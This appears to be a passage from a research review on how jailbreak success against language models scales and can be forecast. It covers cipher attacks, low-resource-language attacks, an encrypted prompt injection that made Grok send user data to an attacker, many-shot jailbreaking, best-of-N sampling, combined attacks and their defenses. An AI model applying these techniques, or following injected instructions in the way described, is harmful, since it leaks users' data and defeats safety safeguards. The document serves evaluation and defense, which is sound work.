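Well-known disguises now rarely work on the leading models, as AI4I found with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Codes invented for the attack have worked better. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) taught random letter codes to several commercial models and drew five samples from each. The success rate was 0% on three older or smaller models, which produced gibberish. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 80% of the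 time, though its answers lacked detail and often broke off. GPT-5.5 complied 20% of the time.

Those results look like the rise and fall in the invented example, but there were only five samples per model, and the codes and methods differed between models. The zeros may also be misleading, because Huang and colleagues had broken Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini on most requests by choosing easier codes. The weaker models in Rivasseau's test may have been safe only from codes that were too hard for them.

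Models have kept getting better at reading encoded text. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to Anthropic models answering test questions in biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. In the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku could not. These figures relate to r in the formula and don't measure how often a model refuses.

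A separate safeguard model can catch attempts that the target model does not refuse. On 25 harmful biology prompts, Anthropic's deployed classifier blocked nearly all attempts with most of the codes. The most complex codes got past it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the target model's performance by about a third.

The evidence on languages is mixed. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of available text and found a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model they tested. They also found that harmful requests in low-resource languages barely activated the internal signals that lead to a refusal. They describe the refusal mechanism as "intact but untriggered", much as mismatched generalization would predict. A literature review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), also reports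 weaker safety in languages with less available text.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for Korean, in which the models it tested gave less help with harmful requests than they did in English. Korean is hardly a rare language, but the paper also cites a study in which some frontier systems gave more harmful answers in English than in lower-resource languages. That study attributes part of the reversal to weaker models' lack of ability, which would put those models on the rising side of the curve.

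Models are probably still weak in many languages. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score for translating low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, while high-resource languages reached 0.85. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found only one model that remained clearly usable on a group of African and South American languages. As other models learn these languages, attacks through them could become more effective unless safety training keeps up.

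### Encrypted instructions, August 2026

Ciphers of this kind only work if the model can decode them itself. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack without that limit. Adversa hid instructions in strongly encrypted text, which no model can read unaided, and got AI systems to decrypt it with their own code-execution tools. The systems then trusted the result because it came from their own tool.

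The attack on xAI's Grok was a prompt injection. A user asked for a summary of a web page, and Grok followed instructions hidden in the page and sent the attacker the user's name, rough location and prompts from the conversation. On Google's Gemini, the attack was a jailbreak that produced content the model normally refuses. Adversa AI told xAI about the problem on June 3 and could still reproduce it on August 19. By then the jailbreak worked far less often on Gemini, but Adversa AI could not tell whether new filters or a new model version was responsible.

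Adversa AI published no success rates, and it sells a product meant to stop such attacks. It also did not establish whether a weaker encoding would have got past the same filters, so the encryption may not have been necessary. The demonstrations do show that the share of coded requests a system can read may jump from zero when a developer adds a tool, and a curve fitted to the abilities of models without that tool would not predict this jump.

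### Training on each code

Developers can respond by adding each new code to safety training. This seems to work for the codes they add, judging by Base64 and the low success rate of known disguises in 2026. But there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the English alphabet alone, so this training can only be enough if it also protects against codes it did not include.

Several results suggest that a model's protection against some attacks does not extend very far to others. GPT-4 refused nearly every request in Base64 but complied with more than half of those in Zulu. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 11 known encodings much better than random ones. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but for every request at least one of their other attacks succeeded. The model also refused a harmless request phrased as a role-play.

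GPT-5.5 is a more hopeful case. It usually refused requests in a random code that it had almost certainly never seen in training, and it wrote its refusals in the code. But when Rivasseau combined the code with a known multi-turn jailbreak, the attack succeeded every time on a somewhat less dangerous request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its attacks on the same principle, that techniques a model resists individually may succeed in combination because the combination lies outside its safety training.

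Step-by-step reasoning may offer broader protection than training on individual codes. Rivasseau's attack required the models to answer without reasoning. With reasoning on, they first decoded the request into plain English, so their ordinary safety training applied whatever the code. Rivasseau gives no success rates for this condition, but had recommended mandatory reasoning to Anthropic, whose Fable 5 does not let users turn reasoning off. However, Gemini was in a reasoning mode when Adversa AI attacked it, and it still followed the instructions after decrypting them.

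Another option, proposed by Rivasseau, is to detect coded conversation of any kind, harmful or not. Huang and colleagues came close to testing this by accident when they used Claude 3 Haiku as a filter. The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero, but the filter also blocked 96% of harmless coded requests. That might be acceptable for a chatbot whose users rarely write in cipher, but not for rare languages, because it would shut out the people who speak them.

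None of these studies trained a model on some codes and then tested it on unseen ones. Huang and colleagues' method could supply codes for both training and testing, at any chosen difficulty.

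## Many-shot prompting

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack Anthropic's models and found that those trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew. Two years later, a new attack, many-shot prompting, tended to work better on larger models. Earlier tests could not have included it at full strength because it needs longer prompts than the models of the time could process.

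### Three sizes and one kind of attacker

Ganguli and colleagues tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions. The first was a plain language model, and the second had 14 sample conversations in its prompt showing a well-behaved assistant. The third wrote 16 answers and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The team trained the fourth with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the scoring model's ratings as the reward. They hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful or offensive answers, mostly in conversations of one to four turns.

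The versions trained with human feedback improved steadily with size in the scoring model's ratings, while the other three stayed flat. No version showed a clear trend in the attackers' own ratings of their success. The improvement therefore appears only in the less independent measure, since the team had trained those models to earn high scores from the same kind of scoring model. The attackers' ratings also have problems, because reviewers who rated a sample of the conversations again often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

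Three sizes are also very few for inferring a trend. Each size was a single trained model, so its result could partly reflect chance variation in that training run. Even if size had no effect, robustness would increase with size across three models one time in six by chance. The larger models also learned from larger scoring models, so the improvement may have come from better feedback.

The attackers were all crowdworkers typing short messages, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. None of them tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. Ganguli and colleagues had found in their own informal tests that role-play broke the models trained with human feedback, but this attack does not appear in the crowdworkers' data, so the trend does not account for it.

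### How the attack works

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word on the list. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a shot. Ganguli and colleagues used it to try to make a model safer by putting 14 sample conversations in the prompt, but the model proved about as easy to attack as one without them.

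*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses in-context learning to overcome safety training. The prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the request the attacker wants answered. The model still refuses after a few examples, but after enough of them it continues the pattern by answering. The basic version requires a developer interface, because ordinary chat websites do not let users insert invented conversation history.

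The attack also needs a large context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's post announcing the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), puts the typical window at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023. By April 2024, some models could take in a million or more. Anil and colleagues used up to 256 examples and prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 270 tokens per example. At that length, a 4,000-token window would have held about 15 examples, which is about as many as researchers used when they tried the attack in 2023. On several kinds of harmful request, Anil and colleagues found that five examples never worked against Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently.

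The team also ran the attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of jailbreaks. The best of the earlier black-box attacks on Claude 2.0 had succeeded on 2% of requests, and only three had worked at all, so together they cannot have succeeded on much more than 6%. Many-shot prompting with 128 examples succeeded on 31%. The team's judge was stricter than the benchmark's own, so the change of judge does not explain the rise. The attack also combines with other jailbreaks, including repeated sampling, and adding published ones raised the success rate on HarmBench to about 40%.

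### The power law

A success rate stays at zero until an attack starts to work, which makes early progress invisible. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a given harmful answer, which can rise long before the model ever gives that answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed

−log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C ÷ nᵃ + K

The left side falls toward zero as the harmful answer becomes certain. C sets the starting level, the exponent a sets how quickly the left side falls as examples are added, and K is the floor, however many examples are added. If K is zero, the equation is an ordinary power law, with slope −a on logarithmic axes and an intercept that depends on C.

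The same kind of curve also fitted six tasks unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions. This suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples, and that a defense that suppressed this ability would also make the model less useful.

With K at zero, the formula gives the number of examples an attacker needs. If the attack works once the left side has fallen to a level L, then

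n = (C ÷ L)^(1/a)

The table applies this to an invented yes-or-no question, where the attacker wants the harmful answer to have a 50% chance.

| Model | C | a | Chance after one example | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.5 | 0.03% | 133 |
| Higher intercept | 16 | 0.5 | 0.00001% | 533 |
| Smaller exponent | 8 | 0.25 | 0.03% | about 17,700 |
| Zero exponent | 8 | 0 | 0.03% | no number is enough |

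Doubling C makes the harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely after one example, so a test with short prompts would show a large improvement. But an attacker could offset this with a prompt four times as long. Halving the exponent would not change the results with one example, but it would increase the number of examples the attacker needs more than a hundredfold.

### Larger models and more training

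Anil and colleagues fitted the power law to models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of a harmful answer. This is compatible with the 2022 trend, because the attacks exploit different things. Training with human feedback may make a large model better at resisting short attempts at persuasion, while its greater skill at learning from examples helps a many-shot attacker.

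The exponent does not always depend on model size. In an appendix, the team fitted an older family of models with a formula in which size affects only the floor and every model has the same exponent. This formula fit two ordinary tasks well but failed on a set of questions about psychopathic traits. Larger models performed better under both formulas, but whether they also learn faster from each example seems to depend on the task.

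The team then measured how safety training changed the curve. Ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. The team also trained models against the attack itself, teaching them to answer harmlessly after up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to about 30. Again only the intercept changed, and Anthropic wrote that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

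A delay can be enough if the model's context window ends before the attack starts to work. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might protect a model whose window stays fixed. But some windows grew about 250-fold between early 2023 and April 2024, far more than the fourfold increase in the invented example. Combining the attack with another jailbreak can also lower the intercept, undoing some of the training's effect.

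*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* offers a theory of why training only delays the attack. In this theory, the model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and safety training sets the starting odds of the harmful one. Each harmful example multiplies those odds by some factor. If that factor is 1.1 and training makes the starting odds 1,000 times lower, the attacker needs about 72 more examples. Under the power law, a higher C multiplies the number of examples needed instead of adding to it. In both accounts, the attacker can offset the training with more examples as long as each one still has some effect.

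### Whether training can flatten the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a different result from training. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The two researchers trained Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal. They also tested a filter that removes the markers separating user from assistant, so an attacker has to make up substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used such substitutes.

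Training flattened the slope on all four sets of requests, which were tested with up to 48 examples. In a set designed to make the model insult the user, the fitted slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. The share of acceptable answers after 48 examples rose from about 4% to at least 97%. The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before.

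Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study to the substitute markers in their training data. Without these markers, the protection did not extend beyond the kinds of attack in the training set. But on one set of harmful requests, the slope stayed clearly negative. They project that the trained model would start complying with these requests at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They could not check this because their tests stopped at 8,192 tokens, although other teams have run the same model with up to 128,000. Their results show that training can change the slope, but not that the slope stays flat over the lengths where the attack is strongest.

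Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 against long-context attacks before this experiment, as Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) point out in *PANDAS*. They ran the plain many-shot attack on several open models, using 520 harmful requests and three tries at each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three of these models.

| Examples | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | GLM-4 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
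| 0 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 7.1% | 34.0% |
| 32 | 31.9% | 8.8% | 32.1% |
| 64 | 45.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| 128 | 41.9% | 11.0% | 32.9% |

Meta's training did not stop the attack on Llama 3.1, which had a higher attack success rate than Qwen 2.5 with 16 or more examples. The three models are about the same size, so size does not explain why the attack worked on one with eight examples but rarely worked on another with 128. The rates for Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 also fell slightly between 64 and 128 examples, so a power law in the likelihood of harmful answers does not guarantee that the success rate keeps rising.

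### Length or examples

The number of examples may not be the right quantity for the horizontal axis. If all examples are about the same length, the prompt gets longer as examples are added, and a fitted curve cannot show whether the number of examples or the prompt length matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, separated the two by filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different numbers of examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 50 clearly harmful requests, repeating each test five times with the examples in a different order.

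Attack success depended mainly on prompt length. The topic of the examples made little difference, and on the Llama models harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones. Even meaningless filler text could produce comparable success rates. With two of the three instructions the team tried, success rose at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. An evaluator who fitted a curve to the middle of that range would have forecast that longer prompts are safer.

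These results are hard to explain by in-context learning alone, since filler text contains no behavior to copy. They also conflict with Anil and colleagues' finding that examples from one narrow topic do not carry over to another. But the two studies tested somewhat different attacks. Kim and colleagues' main experiments also included an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The study may therefore show that long prompts weaken a model's resistance to a second jailbreak. That weakness would be separate from learning by example, and training on many-shot attacks might not fix it.

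### Defenses that change the prompt

Anil and colleagues had more success with defenses that alter the prompt before the model reads it. Placing a warning before and after the prompt reduced the success rate of an attack with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. Putting sample refusals at the start reduced it only to 54%.

The position of the added text may explain much of this difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the same example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to every prompt. On Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without the defense, 58.0% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end, after the user's request.

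The idea came from measurements of the model's internal representations. As the number of harmful examples grows, the representation of a fixed harmful request drifts from the region for harmful requests toward the region for harmless ones. Chen and colleagues argue that each example acts like a small step of harmful training, and that a refusal at the end acts like a step in the opposite direction. Their argument relies on an approximation that assumes the steps are small, and it does not by itself explain why one refusal should outweigh 256 harmful examples. They suggest that safety training has made the model especially sensitive to refusals.

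The defense kept the attack's success rate at or below 4.2% on all four models at every length tested, from 32 to 256 examples. It hardly affected ordinary performance and added about 0.05 seconds per request. Defending with more examples can reduce performance more. In *Posterior Reweighting*, adding eight harmless examples to every prompt lowered one model's average score on standard benchmarks from 79.1 to 76.8.

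Chen and colleagues did not tune any of these attacks to the defense, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The undefended commercial models were already fairly resistant, with attack success rates of 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the study stopped at 256 examples, and at about 270 tokens each, a million-token context window would hold more than 3,000.

### A change that evaluators could see coming

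Many-shot prompting became fairly predictable once researchers knew about it. A developer can use a fitted curve to estimate how many examples an attacker would need on a given model, and to check whether a new round of training has changed the exponent or only the intercept. The results from Kim and colleagues limit how much developers can rely on such estimates, especially for success rates near the end of the context window.

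Before 2024, evaluators might have had some warning if they had plotted the likelihood of a harmful answer against the number of examples in the prompt. The attack already existed with a handful of examples. Its success rate on a well-trained model was close to zero, but the likelihood of a harmful answer could still have been rising with each example. An evaluator who saw that rise could have asked what would happen with 200 examples. The forecast would have been rough, because the models followed the power law only after enough examples.

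The other half of the forecast was public information. Developers advertise the size of their context windows, so anyone could see the growth during 2023. Anil and colleagues describe the longer window as a "seemingly innocuous update" that opened the model to attacks its developers had not expected. Adversa AI's attack on Grok also depended on a feature the developer had added, in this case a code-execution tool. In both cases, an evaluator could have taken the new feature as a reason to rerun old attacks that had failed without it. GCG gave evaluators no such reason, because it worked on models that were already public and required no change by their developers.

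## Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, an attacker submits the same harmful request up to N times, each time with small random changes in form, such as odd capitalization, until the model complies. The prompt stays short, whereas many-shot attacks lengthen it. Best-of-N sampling needs only black-box access, and its success rate rises so smoothly with N that several teams have tried to forecast it.

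### What 10,000 attempts bought in 2024

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., December 2024) tested language models on 159 requests from HarmBench. A plain request, made once, got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. With random changes to the request on each attempt, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Across the models tested, all now old, the ASR after 10,000 attempts ranged from about 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 95% on GPT-4o-mini. The approach also worked with spoken requests and with requests shown as images.

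The number of attempts changed along with the attack, so the rise from 0.6% to 78% is not a discontinuity in the sense used here. Some of the rise comes from repetition alone, since models answer with some randomness and a request refused once may succeed later. The surface changes also contribute a good deal. On the three text models that Hughes and colleagues compared at 500 attempts, the attack succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests with the changes as without them.

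The attack does not seem to find reliable jailbreaks. Text prompts that had already worked succeeded again only about 30% of the time when the team resubmitted them. The team also found no clear pattern separating the changes that succeeded from those that failed.

Thousands of attempts also give the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks a share f of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, Nguyen and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts as 1 − (1 − f)^K. A judge that is wrong once in 1,000 times would then mark 63% of requests as broken after 1,000 attempts, even if every attempt had failed. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand. This introduced a smaller error in the other direction, because the search had already stopped at the flagged answer. A request with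 a false alarm counted as unbroken even if later attempts would have succeeded.

### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues fitted

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where log is the natural logarithm. The left side is zero when the attack breaks every request. The constant a is its value after one attempt, and b sets how quickly it falls as attempts are added. This has the same form as the many-shot power law with a floor of zero, with attempts in place of examples. When ASR is high, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so the formula says that this share shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in attempts.

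The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet determine a and b. At 100 attempts, −log(0.41) is 0.89, and at 10,000 attempts, −log(0.78) is 0.25. A hundredfold increase in attempts divides this value by about 3.6, which gives b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2. The table compares this illustrative two-point fit with the measured rates.

| Attempts | Two-point curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 41% | 41% |
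| 500 | 57% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 78% |
| 100,000 | 88% | not run |

The curve necessarily matches the data at 100 and 10,000 attempts, because those points determined it. The matches at 500 and 1,000 are evidence that the formula has the right shape over this range. The 88% figure is an extrapolation.

The curve also shows diminishing returns. According to Hughes and colleagues, the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $14 for 100 attempts, $135 for 1,000 and $1,352 for 10,000. The first tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by about 22 percentage points, and the second raised it by about 15.

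### Testing the forecast

In a fairer test, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 1,000 attempts, then forecast the result at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio).

Forecasts were accurate for models with a low final ASR but consistently too low for models with a high one. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of this error to how they averaged over possible runs, which assigned no chance of ever breaking to any request still unbroken at the end of the sample. For a developer, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a persistent attacker look weaker than they are.

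Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, find three further problems with fitting a straight line to such data on logarithmic axes. The points are not independent, because the estimates for 10 attempts and for 100 come from the same sample. An ordinary fit also ignores that some points are much less certain than others. Finally, the failure rate may be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly and a small part that shrinks slowly. A fit to few attempts then captures the large part, although the small part determines the result at high N.

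To fix this, they model how difficulty varies between requests and spend more of the test budget on the hard ones. They checked the method against 10,000 real samples per problem, and it tracked the true curve much better than the straight line did.

### Adding many-shot examples

These forecasts all assume the attacker keeps using the same attack. Hughes and colleagues also combined best-of-N sampling with a many-shot prompt of 100 examples. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the many-shot prompt alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Best-of-N alone needed about 6,000 attempts to reach 74%, and the combination reached the same rate in 274. Hughes and colleagues report this as a 28-fold improvement, but 6,000 divided by 274 is about 22.

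For 274 attempts, the two-point curve predicts an ASR of 51%, 23 points too low for the combined attack. A suite that included both attacks separately would not have closed the gap, because its ASR could have been at most about 57% (51% + 6.3%). The combined attack's remaining successes were on requests for which neither attack worked alone.

Combining best-of-N sampling with other added text had even larger effects for images and audio, cutting the number of attempts needed by a factor of up to 68 for images and 250 for audio. Tuning the attack to a particular defense could matter as much. Against Cygnet, a commercial system with several undisclosed safeguards, standard best-of-N sampling succeeded on 5% of requests, and a version adapted to Cygnet succeeded on 67%. A curve fitted to the standard version would have described it correctly but been little help in predicting the adapted version's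 success rate.

*Depth, Not Breadth* combined repeated sampling with a published method for disguising requests and tested the combination on three open models protected by a defense called SAGE. A single attempt with the disguise succeeded on less than 5% of requests, as did ordinary best-of-N sampling with 100 attempts. The combination succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15% of requests on the three models. Many of the answers were of little practical use, and counting only those with usable specifics lowers the rates to 24%, 8% and 1%. By this stricter count, the combination still clearly beats either method alone on the first model, but the gain on the other two is uncertain.

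The same paper, however, cites a study that tried every ordered pair of 12 text transformations on three models and found that most pairs did no better than the individual transformations. An attacker only has to find one of the exceptions, and the curves for the separate attacks do not show which pair that will be.

### Why unequal requests produce a power law

A power law in the number of attempts is odd because, for a request with success probability p per attempt, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that the failure rate for each request did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average over requests.

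The power law arises because requests differ enormously in p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. After N attempts, the attacker has probably broken the requests with p well above 1/N but not those with p well below it. The share still unbroken is therefore close to the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share is proportional to (1/N)^b, the unbroken share falls as the power law N^(−b).

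In a hypothetical example, half of all requests succeed on 10% of attempts, a quarter on 1%, an eighth on 0.1%, a sixteenth on 0.01% and the last sixteenth on 0.001%.

| Attempts | Share still unbroken |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, the unbroken share follows a power law with b ≈ 0.3, halving with each tenfold increase in attempts. Each group's unbroken share falls exponentially, but the overall share falls more slowly because harder groups remain. Beyond 10,000 attempts, no harder groups are left, and the overall share drops sharply.

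Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. If f(p) is the density of requests with success probability p, and f(p) behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, then the average follows a power law with exponent b. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Their result also explains an exception in the 2024 data. The success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because the attack broke every request within the budget, leaving no long tail of very hard ones.

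The exponent b therefore depends on the list of requests as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such tails are common partly because people design benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty. Hughes and colleagues found that mostly the same requests were hard on most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. An evaluator who replaced the hardest tenth of the list with easy requests would get a different exponent for the same model.

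The average success rate per attempt can also mislead, because it does not show how successes are distributed across requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on one model, and a separate filter stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker had broken 12 of the 100 requests under SAGE and 10 under the filter. About 20 times as many attempts succeeded under the filter, but they were spread over roughly the same number of requests.

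### The Beta model

If difficulty determines the curve, a forecaster can estimate the spread of difficulty and calculate the curve from it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero it has exactly the form that Schaeffer and colleagues require, so it produces a power law with exponent α. Once an evaluator has measured the ASR at n attempts and estimated α, the forecast for a larger number N is

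1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should be unbroken after 1,000.

The Beta model's main advantage is on requests with no successes. A naive forecast uses each request's observed success rate, so it counts a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The Beta model uses results from the other requests to estimate how many of these are probably just hard to break. Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 100 attempts per request to forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 12.04 percentage points for the naive forecasts and 1.66 for the Beta model's.

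They also found that comparing two attacks on a single attempt can misidentify which is more effective over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random surface changes at first succeeded less often than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but overtook it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the surface changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model on 75.2%.

### Whether the exponent is constant

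In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Marco Biroli challenges the power law itself with a physical model of jailbreaking. In it, each request has a barrier of height E, and an attempt gets over it with probability e^(−E). Five numbers describe a language model's barriers: the typical level of basic safety and its spread across requests, the typical susceptibility to surface changes and its spread, and the correlation between safety and susceptibility.

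The barriers roughly follow a bell curve, so extremely high barriers are rarer than under a power law. Under the Beta model, the share of requests shrinks by the same factor for each tenfold drop in p, as it mostly did in the invented example. With a bell curve of barriers, that factor grows with each drop, and the exponent therefore climbs slowly as N grows. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

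Biroli fitted both models to data from two open Qwen models, using 100 random variations of each request and 300 answers to each variation, and tested them on up to 10,000 variations per request, with one answer each. The barrier model's estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and nearly 2 on the other. On the smaller Qwen model, the two estimates were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only when the unbroken share had fallen below 0.1%, which is less than one request on a list of 400. On the larger one, their accuracy differed sooner, within a few hundred attempts.

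*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) suggests a different departure from the power law. It found that the unbroken share falls as a power law when the attacker adds weak optimized text to the request or none at all, but can fall exponentially when the text is strong, such as a GCG suffix. The paper's explanation is that the power law continues when some requests are almost perfectly safe, because there is always a harder one left to break. If the added text gives even the safest request some minimum chance of failure, repeated attempts soon break them all. The exponential fall appeared on a small Llama model, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law under attack.

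Biroli thinks the length of the list can cause an exponential fall. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, that request alone determines the curve. The last two rows of the invented example show this effect. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential fall began later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. Biroli's explanation does not rule out Halder and colleagues' mechanism, since a strong suffix could also raise the minimum chance of failure. But it does make an exponential fall on a short list weak evidence for a change in the underlying law.

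Neither side's evidence settles the question for leading models. Biroli tested open models with three to nine billion parameters, and mostly added noise to their internal representation of the text, which requires white-box access. The absolute rates also depended heavily on the judge. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, they considered only 14% of those flagged by the main judge harmful. For a stricter judge the figure was 79%, and with that judge the barrier model still forecast better than the Beta model.

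The exponent for the unbroken share drifts much less in the 2024 figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than in Biroli's models. It works out to 0.20 between 100 and 1,000 attempts and 0.23 between 1,000 and 10,000. The exponent rises, as Biroli predicts, but a constant one would have worked well enough for this model.

### A composed attack with two peaks

The Beta model did worse on the combined attack in *Depth, Not Breadth*. The paper stopped at 100 attempts while the success rate was still rising, so it fitted a Beta curve to estimate the rate at 1,000, with an extra parameter for requests on which the attack never succeeds. At 100 attempts, the fit gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% for the three language models, while the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%.

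The mix of very easy and very hard requests gave the distribution two peaks, which a single Beta curve of the kind the team fitted could not reproduce. The team had changed Feng and colleagues' model and estimated its parameters differently, so this was not a clean test of their method. Feng and colleagues' preferred formula also starts from the measured ASR, so it always matches that point. It could still get the exponent wrong, especially for a combined attack, because each ingredient may work well on a different group of requests.

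A simpler problem with strong defenses is that they leave too few successes for any formula to give a precise forecast. On the model with the 15% rate, only 22 of 10,000 attempts succeeded. A second run gave a rate of 8% instead of 15%, although almost the same share of attempts succeeded.

### How far ahead a curve can see

Within one attack class, these forecasts work well over a roughly tenfold increase in attempts, as long as nothing else changes. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted values are specific to a particular combination of attacker, model, judge and requests. Within such a combination, the forecasts stay fairly accurate with fewer requests. The average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. They also used 200 attempts per request to forecast how many attempts an attacker would need. They predicted that one attack would reach 95%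 after 466 attempts, and it took 484. Two other predictions were off by about 12% and 19%.

Longer forecasts depend more on the formula and less on the data. Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N sampling might eventually break any request, but their formula approaches 100% for any a and any positive b. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% of requests were unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The ASR at 100,000 attempts would still be 78% if those requests can never break, but about 96% if each breaks once in 50,000 attempts on average. Either way, a request would usually survive 10,000 attempts, so the failures alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The two-point curve's 88% lies between them because of the formula's assumptions about the tail.

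The attacker also has to keep making independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method because an attacker who learns from each refusal changes p. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes forecasts for specific requests instead of a whole benchmark, but it too extrapolates from sampled behavior.

Evaluators can test combinations of known attacks, because the component attacks are already public, and they do not need 10,000 attempts for each pair. Hughes and colleagues propose running new variations on a small set of requests and comparing how steeply the success rate rises as attempts increase. A hundred attempts per request would have been enough to expose the combined attack on SAGE, which neither component's own curve had given any reason to expect.

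## What happens to fitted scaling curves when the attack changes

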